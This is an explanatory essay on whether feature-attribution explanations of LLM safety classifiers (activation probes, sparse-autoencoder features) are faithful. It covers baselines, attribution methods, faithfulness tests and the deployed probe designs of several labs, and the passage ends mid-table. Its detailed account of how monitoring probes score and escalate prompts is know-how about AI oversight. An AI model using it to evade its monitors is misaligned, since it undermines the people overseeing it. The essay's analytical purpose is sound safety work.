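# Are feature-attribution explanations of safety classifiers faithful, and how do dataset artefacts distort them?

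## Safety classifiers and how an attribution divides their scores

A safety classifier labels inputs to a language model as malicious or benign. Companies that offer language models use these classifiers to catch requests for dangerous instructions, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (commands hidden in an email or web page that an automated assistant reads). The classifier outputs a single number, called a score. Feature-attribution methods explain the score for one input by dividing it among the input's features, then listing those with the largest shares as reasons. This list can be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader, without being faithful, meaning accurate about what the classifier did.

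Suppose a drama teacher asks an assistant to play a villain who explains why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia, and the classifier blocks the prompt. Three people might read an explanation of the block. The teacher wants to know what in the prompt caused it, so that she can rephrase the prompt or complain. A security analyst at the company wants to know whether the alert is an attack or a false alarm. The developer who built the classifier wants to know what it learned. If it reacts to role-play itself, because most of the role-play in its training data came from jailbreaks, then the training data need work. An attribution is arithmetic on the classifier's own numbers, so it directly answers only the developer's question. The teacher has to infer what was wrong with the prompt, and the analyst has to infer what the user intended, and even a correct attribution can mislead them when they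 do so.

*Looking Inside*, a post by the security vendor Zenity Labs, gives the commercial reason for wanting lists of features. An operator who has blocked a user could find out why by reading the whole conversation, or by paying to run another language model on it. But customers may not want to hand over unredacted transcripts, and the reading either happens after the event or has to cover every conversation, including harmless ones. An analyst can use a list of features without the transcript. The list's faithfulness then matters more, because an analyst who cannot see the prompt has nothing to check the list against.

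### From a prompt to a score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The standard recipe is to collect labelled examples, pick a layer, and train a logistic regression on that layer's activations (Tillman and Mossing, 2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*).

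The study at the centre of this subject, by an employee of Zenity, follows the recipe closely. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47 per cent of them malicious, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. For each prompt he kept the activation at the last token of the user's message, a position from which the model can draw on everything before it. In the final layer this is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the logit. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, positive logits to higher probabilities and negative ones to lower, through the function

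σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The operator then sets a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags every prompt with a logit above zero. At 0.9, the more conservative setting that Fomin also reports, the logit has to exceed about 2.2. A prompt with a logit of 1.0 is therefore blocked at 0.5 but passes at 0.9, although its attribution is the same. The threshold is part of the answer to the teacher's question, but no feature list includes it.

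Attributions usually divide the logit rather than the probability, because a feature's effect on the probability depends on how much evidence the other features have already supplied. For example, adding 2 to a logit of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while adding 2 to a logit of 4 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998. A linear probe computes its logit by adding the features' contributions, so the shares can be exact.

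Probes appeal to developers because they need very little extra computation. The language model computes its activations anyway, and the probe only has to multiply them by its weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that uses activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The system it describes, built at Anthropic to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a second, larger classifier. In December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of production traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent.

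Other developers have moved in the same direction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes now deployed in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists new activation classifiers that can intervene while the Sol and Terra models are still answering, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the later Astra model's safeguards as building on that work. The question of whether attributions are faithful therefore concerns a type of classifier in daily use, although the production versions are often more complicated than Fomin's, in ways that become relevant below.

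### Why explanations use sparse features

A developer could attribute the logit to the 4,096 raw numbers in an activation. The arithmetic would be exact, but the result would be uninterpretable because single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. If neuron 2,417 received a large share of the logit, that share could reflect any of its concepts. A list of such neurons would be no use to the analyst and little use to the developer.

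A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation vector in a form that is easier to interpret. Its encoder maps the vector to a much longer one in which nearly all entries are zero. The autoencoder Fomin used was trained on layer 27 of the Llama model and has 131,072 units, with an average of 47 active at a given token. Each unit is a feature, with an activation strength at each token. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one concept, because the longer vector has room for many concepts to have their own unit.

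A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and summarising what they have in common. Fomin's labels come from examples in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. A typical label in the Zenity post describes questions that ask how to make dangerous chemicals. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* that this procedure reveals the contexts in which a feature is active but does not establish what causes it to be active or what effects it has downstream. Each line of an attribution list therefore combines an attribution calculated for a numbered unit with a label that interprets that unit. If the label is wrong or too narrow, the line is misleading even when the attribution is correct.

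To get such a list, a developer trains a logistic regression on the SAE features instead of the raw activations. The main reason is legibility, since the evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features outperformed the model's hidden states on safety-critical text classification. Fomin tested on whole datasets held out of training and found that raw activations did better on Llama, while SAE features did better on Google's Gemma-3-27B. His main classifier and the one in the Zenity post therefore run on raw activations, with a second classifier on SAE features to supply the explanations.

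### Dividing the logit

Write zⱼ for the activation of feature j on a given prompt, wⱼ for its weight and b for the bias. The logit is

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b.

The formula is a sum with one term per feature, so the most obvious attribution gives feature j the share wⱼzⱼ. The shares and the bias add up exactly to the logit. Fomin uses wⱼzⱼ as the influence of a feature.

As an invented example, suppose three features are active on the teacher's prompt. One responds to role-play, one to the end of a chat message and one to household advice. Their weights are 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, and their activations are 1.0, 6.0 and 2.0. Multiplying each weight by its activation gives shares of 2.0, 9.0 and −2.0, so the end-of-message feature ranks first, far ahead of role-play. The shares sum to 9.0, and adding the bias of −8.0 gives a logit of 1.0, or a probability of 0.73. This is above the threshold of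 0.5, so the classifier blocks the prompt.

This is an odd thing to tell the teacher. Every prompt ends, and the probe reads its activation precisely at the end of the user's message, so this feature is active for everybody. Suppose that its average activation is 5.8, against 6.0 on this prompt, and that the averages for the other two features are 0.1 and 0.5. A second attribution formula counts only the departure from the average:

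share of feature j = wⱼ(zⱼ − E[zⱼ]),

where E[zⱼ] is the average activation of the feature over some set of reference prompts. The shares are now 1.8, 0.3 and −1.5. They add up to 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is the base value, the logit that a prompt with average activations would receive.

| Feature | Weight | Activation | Share against zero | Average activation | Share against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
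| Role-play | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| End of a chat message | 1.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Household advice | −1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Bias or base value | | | −8.0 | | 0.4 |
| Logit | | | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

The end-of-message feature ranks first by size in the first column and last in the second because the columns use different baselines for the same classifier and prompt. A baseline is the reference input against which the formula measures each feature. The first column uses a prompt on which every feature is inactive, and the second uses an average prompt. On an average prompt, the end-of-message feature adds 8.7 to the logit, which roughly cancels the bias of −8.0. The feature is therefore in effect part of the constant, and only the second formula treats it that way.

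Both formulas describe the classifier correctly, but they make different comparisons. Setting the end-of-message feature to zero would lower the logit to −8.0, and the prompt would pass. Setting it to its average would give a logit of 0.7, and the prompt would still be blocked. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes from a survey of these methods that every attribution rests on assumptions, and that a list of shares has a meaning only together with the reference that produced it. Besides zero and the mean, the paper lists samples from the training data and references built for the purpose, such as a paraphrase of a sentence.

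The teacher wants to know how her prompt differs from prompts that pass, but in a benchmark like Fomin's, where nearly half the prompts are attacks, the average prompt is a blend of attacks and ordinary requests. A feature common to attacks will stand out less against that average than against the traffic of a working service. In the invented case, the base value of 0.4 is above the threshold of zero, so the classifier would flag a prompt with average activations too. The second column therefore explains why the logit is 1.0 and not 0.4, but not why the prompt crossed the threshold. A baseline of typical benign prompts would come closer to answering the teacher's question, and a baseline of past false alarms might suit the analyst better than either.

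The baseline also determines whether inactive features can appear in the explanation. With a baseline of zero, an inactive feature has a share of zero, so a prompt with 47 active features out of 131,072 gets a list of at most 47 entries. If the baseline is the average activation, inactive features can have nonzero shares. For example, a feature for the layout of business letters might have a weight of −3.0 and an average activation of 0.4. On a prompt that looks nothing like a business letter, its share is −3.0 × (0 − 0.4), or +1.2. A prompt can therefore be blocked partly because it lacks the characteristics of ordinary text. An attribution against zero leaves such reasons in the bias, so they don't appear in the explanation.

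Fomin's paper uses both formulas. The explanations use wⱼzⱼ, while one of his measures for comparing groups of features uses the version with the average. The difference may matter in practice. In his published list for a flagged role-play prompt, the third-ranked feature has a modest weight of 1.77 and an activation of 6.09, much like the end-of-message feature above. Without the feature's average activation, a reader cannot tell whether it was unusually active on that prompt or is active on nearly all prompts.

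### Where the standard methods coincide

For a linear classifier, the attribution methods in common use give exactly the products above. Let uⱼ be the baseline activation of feature j, which can be zero, an average or any other value.

SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory, starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. It measures how much the score changes when feature j switches and averages this change over all possible switching orders. In a linear classifier, the change is wⱼ(zⱼ − uⱼ) in every order, so the average is too.

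Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point it takes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with feature j. It averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference zⱼ − uⱼ. The gradient of a linear score is wⱼ everywhere, so the attribution is again wⱼ(zⱼ − uⱼ).

Gradient-times-input computes the gradient once, at the input, and multiplies it by the same distance. When the gradient is constant, this gives the same result. All three methods reduce to wⱼzⱼ when the baseline is zero.

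Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment on film reviews shows this identity in practice. They ran the reviews through GPT-2 Small, an early language model, encoded the activations with an SAE of 32,768 features, and trained probes to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. On the linear probe the three methods gave identical rankings, as they had to, so the researchers kept the comparison only as a check on their code. If a vendor reports that SHAP and integrated gradients agree about a linear probe, that agreement follows from the algebra and is not independent evidence for the attribution.

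SHAP also depends on a rule for what value to give a feature that is "switched off". The usual rule replaces it with a value from the reference set regardless of the other features. An alternative keeps to realistic combinations and takes the expected score given the features already switched on. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent. SAE features from the same text seldom are, because a prompt that activates a role-play feature is likely to activate others for fiction or dialogue. Under the alternative rule, such features share credit, and the simple product is no longer the SHAP value, even for a linear probe.

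The three methods give different attributions when the classifier itself is nonlinear. For example, the score f = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1) stays at zero until the two features sum to more than 1, then rises one for one with their sum. An input with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1 has a score of f = 2, and we compare it with a baseline of zero.

- SHAP considers two orders. If feature 1 switches on first, it adds 1 and feature 2 then adds 1. If feature 2 goes first, it adds nothing and feature 1 then adds 2. The averages are 1.5 and 0.5.
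- Integrated gradients finds a gradient of zero on the first third of the line and 1 on the rest. The shares are two thirds of 2 and two thirds of 1, or about 1.33 and 0.67.
- Gradient-times-input looks only at the end point, where the gradient is 1, and gives 2 and 1. These add up to 3, although the score is 2.

The first two disagree even though both satisfy completeness, the requirement that the shares add up to the difference between the score and its baseline. This is because there is no single correct way to divide the credit for passing the threshold together. Xie and Al-Moubayed saw the same effect at a larger scale. They trained a second probe, with one hidden layer of 32 units, on 116 of the SAE features. The correlations between the methods' rankings of those features now ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, where 1 would mean identical order. Tests of faithfulness are needed to check whether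 any of these rankings matches the effect of changing the features.

Production classifiers are partly nonlinear, so the exact division only partly applies to them. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected at Google DeepMind passes each token's activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Gradient-times-input would give every token outside the highest-scoring window a share of zero, even if a second window scored almost as high and would have triggered the block by itself. An analyst could then conclude that only one phrase was responsible, even though the prompt contained two that could each trigger the block.

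Anthropic's design is more favourable to exact attribution, but only for part of the score. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the probe's logit over successive tokens and read activations from many layers. Averages and sums of linear scores are also linear, so the smoothed logit still divides exactly. When the probe escalates an exchange, however, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the logit of a fine-tuned language model, which does not divide this way. The system's refusals depend on this sum, so an attribution that covers only the probe would be exact for the probe's term but would leave out the language model's contribution.

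### What a large weight does not show

With a linear probe and an explicit baseline, each feature's share of the score is exact. However, a large positive weight doesn't show that a feature is a sign of malice, partly because weights depend on the scale of the activations. A feature whose activation rarely exceeds 0.1 needs a weight of 20 to contribute as much as a feature that reaches 2 with a weight of 1. Multiplying the weight by the activation corrects for scale, but even with a perfect baseline, a large result doesn't show that the feature is a sign of malice.

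A classifier can give weight to a feature that has no association with malice because that feature corrects an error in another one. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Stefan Haufe and colleagues, 2014) describes this effect in classifiers of brain recordings. A sensor that picks up only background noise can receive a large weight, because subtracting that noise cleans up the signal from a neighbouring sensor.

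The same argument applies to prompts. In this example, feature A responds to harmful requests, but more weakly when the text is not in English. Feature B responds only to non-English text. The four kinds of prompt (harmful or harmless, in English or not) are equally common, so language and harmfulness are unrelated. The classifier computes its logit as 4A + 4B − 6.

| Prompt | A | B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
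| Benign, English | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign, other language | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Malicious, English | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Malicious, other language | 1 | 1 | +2 |

Feature A alone cannot separate malicious prompts from benign ones, because it has the value 1 both for a benign English prompt and for a malicious prompt in another language. With feature B added, the classifier makes no mistakes. B gets the same weight as A, even though exactly half of the prompts are malicious whether or not B is active.

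For the malicious prompt in the other language, A and B each receive a share of 4 against a baseline of zero. Against the average, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, the share of A is 4 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the share of B is 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. The base value is 0, so the whole logit of 2 is attributed to B, the language of the prompt. The average baseline avoided a meaningless explanation for the teacher, but here it gives a worse explanation than zero does. The variant of SHAP that respects the correlation between the features gives each of them a share of 1, which is less distorted but still credits a feature that carries no information about malice by itself.

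These attributions all describe the classifier's behaviour accurately. If B went to zero on this prompt, the logit would drop from 2 to −2 and the prompt would pass, so the classifier does depend on B, and the developer can use that fact. But a user who reads that the system flagged the prompt for its language will conclude that the system treats other languages as suspicious. That is untrue in this case, because the benign prompt in the same language has a logit of −2, the same as its English counterpart.

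Haufe and colleagues proposed supplementing the weights with each feature's covariance with the classifier's score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across many inputs. In the example, this covariance is 1 for A and 0 for B. It is a poor description of the classifier's arithmetic, in which B counts as much as A, but it correctly separates the feature that tracks malice from the one that only corrects for language. An analyst cannot make that separation from the weights alone or the attributions alone. It requires examining how each feature behaves across benign and malicious prompts, so the result depends on which prompts the developer collected.

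## What faithfulness requires and why its tests disagree

A faithful explanation accurately represents how the system reached its output, whether or not people find it plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because much of the research on explaining language systems had blurred it. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons the model never used and sees nothing to cast doubt on them. A security analyst who has a list of features but no access to the prompt is in much the same position.

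An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because highlighted punctuation leads them to distrust the prediction, yet the highlights contain no information about how the model works. A vendor's finding that analysts sort alerts faster with feature lists is therefore evidence that the lists are useful, not that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also oppose using human ratings of explanations to test faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model.

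Faithfulness is also separate from the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier wrongly blocks the drama teacher's prompt because of the role-play, a faithful explanation gives the role-play as the reason. An explanation that gave dangerous chemicals as the reason would make the classifier look better but hide the fault from the developer. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs that all three of its models classified correctly with inputs they all got wrong. One of its explanation methods, Feature Ablation, replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the output. The method's mean faithfulness scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 on the correct predictions and from 0.79 to 0.99 on the wrong ones, out of a maximum of 1.

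Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation, so one can always find an input on which it misdescribes the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and range of inputs, which requires measurement.

### Three measurements

Such measurements are necessary because attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Most tests of faithfulness change the input and measure the effect on the score.

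Two of the best-known tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that support their answers with extracts from a text. Let s(x) be the score for the class that the classifier chose, which for a blocked prompt is the probability that it is malicious, and let R be the set of features that the explanation names. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

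comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted).

A low sufficiency value is good, despite the metric's name, because it means the listed features keep the score high by themselves. A high comprehensiveness value is good because it means the score falls without them. Sufficiency therefore tests whether the listed features are enough for the decision, and comprehensiveness tests whether the decision depends on them.

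A high comprehensiveness score cannot establish that a list includes all the features needed for the prediction, although DeYoung and colleagues describe the measure as checking this. A classifier might give a high score only when role-play and chemicals occur together. Deleting role-play would then remove the classifier's whole score, so a list that names only role-play would get the best possible comprehensiveness score despite omitting chemicals. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were the best available, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

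Neither formula uses the size of the attributions, only which features made the list. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, does use the numbers. The tester chooses a set of perturbations, each of which subtracts some amount Iⱼ from each feature j. The attributions φⱼ predict how far the score should fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

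infidelity = E[(φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + … − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

A low value is good. This test treats the attributions as a forecast of how the score will respond to changes.

In this formula, φⱼ is a rate of change, like a weight in a linear probe. The end-of-message feature on the teacher's prompt had a weight of 1.5 and an activation of 6.0. Removing it subtracts 6.0 from the activation, so the predicted fall in the logit is 1.5 × 6.0 = 9.0, which matches the actual fall. A linear probe's weights always have an infidelity of zero. But a tester who enters the feature's share of the logit, 9.0, instead of its weight gets a prediction of 9.0 × 6.0 = 54 and a squared error of 2,025, even though the attribution is exactly right. Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating explanations that give rates of change separately from those that give shares. For shares like Fomin's wⱼzⱼ, the perturbation should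 turn a feature off completely and count as 1.

Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the amount by which an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that never changes has the lowest possible sensitivity, so a vendor could get a perfect score by giving every blocked user the same explanation.

### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders. In this invented example, a classifier responds to three cues in a prompt, and we know its score for every combination of them.

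| Cues present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

The prompt contains all three cues and scores 0.9, but each explanation may include only one cue. Keeping only A lowers the score by 0.4, to 0.5, while keeping only C lowers it by 0.6, to 0.3. A is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, which favours the smaller drop. Deleting A, the strongest cue by itself, lowers the score by only 0.1, to 0.8, because B and C together nearly make up for its absence. Deleting C lowers the score by 0.3, to 0.6, because A and B are a poor substitute for it, even though C is weak by itself. C is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, which favours the larger drop.

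Which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations, so infidelity does not settle which explanation is faithful. If the tester deletes one cue at a time, attributions of 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C predict every drop in the score perfectly. If the tester deletes two at a time, the score drops by 0.4 without B and C, 0.5 without A and C, and 0.6 without A and B. Only attributions of 0.35 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for C add up to these drops, and they rank the cues in the reverse order. SHAP gives all three cues the same credit, about 0.27 each. Yeh and colleagues prove that, depending on the perturbations, the explanation with the lowest infidelity can be the gradient, the effect of deleting single features, or the Shapley value.

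For a linear probe, sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot conflict in this way when both use the same baseline. Deleting the named features lowers the logit by the sum of their shares, and keeping only those features lowers it by the sum of the other shares. These two drops always add up to the same total, so among lists of a given length, the one whose shares have the largest sum scores best on both tests. Measuring the drops in probability gives the same ranking, because probability always rises with the logit. The conflict over A and C arises because the effect of each cue depends on which others are present.

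But the choice of baseline can still reverse the result of both tests. With a baseline of zero, keeping only the end-of-message feature gives a teacher's logit of 1.0 and deleting it gives −8.0, while the figures for role-play are −6.0 and −1.0. The end-of-message feature therefore scores better on both tests. With the average prompt as the baseline, keeping only role-play gives 2.2 and deleting it gives −0.8, while the end-of-message feature gives 0.7 either way, so role-play scores better on both. If the tester deletes words from the prompt instead of features from the probe's input, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict again, because the deletion affects the score through the language model, whose layers combine words nonlinearly.

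### An incomplete requirement or unreliable tests

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove with a four-feature example that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, but an incomplete one. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, and only a definite statement can be accurate or inaccurate. The list "role-play, dangerous chemicals" isn't definite, because it could mean that the score depends on these features, that they are enough to produce it, or that they have the largest effects in some ranking. Someone has to choose one of these meanings before anyone can check whether the list is accurate.

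They rewrite eight published tests in a common form, which consists of the altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for judging the score on each, and a way to combine the judgements. The tests fall into three families:

- In tests of correspondence, such as infidelity, the attributions should predict or track the changes in the score.
- In tests of dependence, such as comprehensiveness, disturbing the named features should move the score.
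- In tests of retained support and invariance, such as sufficiency, the named features should keep the score high without the others, or disturbing the others should make little difference.

On this view, the choice between families depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues work through the example of the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, and the same reasoning applies to a safety classifier. The teacher's list should pass a test of dependence that uses altered inputs resembling prompts she could plausibly send. The analyst's list should name content that would justify an alarm by itself, which is closer to sufficiency. Correspondence matters most for the developer, who has to predict the effect of changing the training data or the features.

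Some difficulties remain even after choosing a purpose. If a prompt contains two phrases that would each trigger the block, deleting either one leaves the classifier's score high. A list with only one of them therefore gets a comprehensiveness mark near zero, and only a list with both does well. The teacher needs both phrases, so the low mark for the shorter list is appropriate, but the developer of the explanation has to allow lists long enough to include both.

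Other researchers attribute the disagreement to bad measurement. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues which found that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, Feature Ablation scored highly on a test that, like the method itself, perturbs features and records the change in the output. The researchers suspect that this similarity inflated its scores. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, averaged only 0.21 to 0.57 on the same test. On a second test, which removes features in order of importance, the two methods scored almost the same.

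*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives stronger evidence by showing how a developer can game sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The developer adds a detector for inputs with words removed, so that the classifier can respond differently to them than to complete inputs. The paper combines the two measures into one score, where higher is better. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, this trick raised the score of LIME, another attribution method, from 0.16 to 1.00, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.4. On a dataset about medical trials, the trick raised the score of explanations made of randomly chosen words from −0.16 to 0.50, above the 0.01 that LIME scored without it.

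Each side explains a different part of the disagreement. In the conflict over A and C, Shanklin and colleagues are right that the two tests check different statements. Every score in that example is exact, so better measurement would not resolve the conflict. The gamed results have a different explanation. The altered classifier does lose confidence when random words are removed, so the formula describes its behaviour correctly, but the behaviour occurs only on inputs with missing words. It is no evidence of how the classifier treats complete prompts. Shanklin and colleagues could call this a poor choice of comparisons, but it is hard to think of a use that would justify that choice. A developer therefore has to decide what the list means and then check separately that the altered inputs are a fair basis for testing it.

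### Inputs unlike any in training

Deleting words often produces text that nobody would write. The teacher asked for a villain who explains why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. If a tester deletes "why nobody should", the result is ungrammatical and, if anything, more alarming. The classifier learned from complete prompts, so its score on the remaining text is an extrapolation. The score may change because of the broken grammar, the changed meaning or the missing words, and the test cannot separate these effects.

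Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into their definition of faithfulness. Attributions have to predict the effect of a change, and the change has to be of a kind that the model met in training. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a language model called Steerling-8B on text in which a mask replaces some of the words. A tester can therefore mask a word without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. This is a company's account of its own product, but the logic is sound for models trained in this way. The Llama model that Fomin used is an ordinary next-word predictor, so a mask would be as unfamiliar an input as a gap.

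Testing on SAE features avoids ungrammatical inputs but can still produce impossible ones. For example, setting the end-of-message feature to zero describes a prompt that does not end. A linear probe will still return an arithmetically correct logit, but no user could send such a prompt. Average activations can be just as artificial. If a role-play feature is nearly always either inactive or close to 1, it will rarely take its average value of 0.1. The probe's arithmetic also doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the feature inside the language model, which requires a separate experiment.

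Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the features an explanation ranks highest from every input in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. Because the new model is trained on inputs with those features missing, their absence no longer causes errors just by being unfamiliar.

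A drawback of ROAR is that it examines a different model. Suppose the jailbreaks in a training set share a role-play opening and an unusual closing line, and the original classifier relies entirely on the opening. Once the tester removes the openings and retrains, the new classifier learns to use the closing line and is almost as accurate as before. An explanation that names role-play would then score poorly under ROAR, even though it describes the original classifier perfectly. The developer may be glad to learn that the data contain a substitute for role-play, but the retrained classifier cannot show why the original one blocked the teacher. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model as well as its inputs.

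### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees only the attributions for one input and wants to infer how the score would respond if one feature changed. It covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity requires that, when the score is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone. For a sufficiently rich class of models, no way of reading such attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing.

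A case with one feature shows why. Let z be the feature's activation, which is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Classifier F has the score z, and classifier G has the score 3z up to z = 1 and 4 − z after that. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 2 in both cases. But a slightly higher activation would raise F's score and lower G's. The attribution correctly accounts for the total change from the baseline, but it doesn't show how the score would respond to a further increase in activation, which is what the user wanted to know.

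The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which nearly always holds in practice, and the class of possible models must include enough functions with bends in them, like G. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and Bilodeau and colleagues explicitly exempt them. For a linear probe, the attribution is wⱼ(zⱼ − uⱼ), so anyone who knows the activation and the baseline can divide it by their difference to recover the weight, which gives the effect of any change in that feature.

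This fails when a feature is at its baseline. If the baseline is zero, an inactive feature with a weight of 3 has a share of zero. If the teacher's next draft activates it at a strength of 1, the logit rises by 3, which she could not have predicted from the attributions for her earlier draft. The exemption also covers only changes to the probe's own inputs. The teacher can change only words, which affect the score through the whole language model, and that model is not linear. For well-defined questions like hers, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model many times, which here means submitting reworded prompts and seeing which ones pass.

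*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a result that does apply to linear probes, but it concerns rankings meant to hold across models. Suppose a role-play feature and a dialogue feature always appear together, each with an activation of 1. One probe gives them weights of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. The two features together add 4 to the logit in either probe, so both probes make the same decisions on every real prompt, but a faithful ranking puts role-play first for one probe and dialogue first for the other. No ranking can order every pair of features, stay the same for both probes and be faithful to both. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which is that some equally good models rank the features differently. The paper's cases include Lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to put all the weight on one of two near-identical features.

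The two probes also show that the definition of faithfulness is ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that gives the two probes different attributions is unfaithful. But if faithfulness concerns the arithmetic inside a probe, a method that gives them the same attributions is unfaithful. The theorem allows an exact explanation of either probe, but it means that a developer who wants one ranking to hold for both has to report the two features as tied, or average the attributions over several trained probes and accept that the result may not match any one of them.

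## Which system the explanation describes

A list of features for a blocked prompt could describe any of three systems: a probe that takes SAE features as input, the probe whose score decides whether to block, or the language model that supplies both probes with activations. In the setup Fomin studied, these are separate computations, so a list can describe one exactly and be wrong about the others.

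Explaining the probe on SAE features faithfully takes almost no extra work, because each product wⱼzⱼ is exactly feature j's contribution to the logit, measured against a baseline of zero. But the drama teacher wants to know why the system blocked her, and this probe may not have made that decision.

### One probe decides and another explains

Fomin's main classifier uses activations from layer 31. The explanations come from a second classifier, which uses SAE features from layer 27, the deepest layer for which he had a ready-made SAE. The Zenity Labs post says the second classifier can run alongside the main one with negligible overhead, and it presents the features as the reason the system called a prompt malicious. That inference is valid only if the two classifiers reach the same decisions for the same reasons.

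Fomin's own results suggest that they often reach different decisions. Over all the datasets, each left out of training in turn, the main probe had an AUC of 0.912 and the SAE probe 0.838. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

Two probes with different AUCs could still agree on most prompts. The difference between their accuracies on a dataset gives the minimum share of prompts on which they disagree. On BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the main probe was right on 63.1 per cent of prompts and the SAE probe on 26.1 per cent, both at a threshold of 0.5. Each probe gives a yes or a no, so they disagree whenever only one is right. They therefore disagree on at least 37.0 per cent of the prompts, if the main probe is right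 wherever the SAE probe is, and on at most 89.2 per cent, if they are never right on the same prompt.

| Dataset left out of training | Content | Main probe correct (%) | SAE probe correct (%) | Minimum disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
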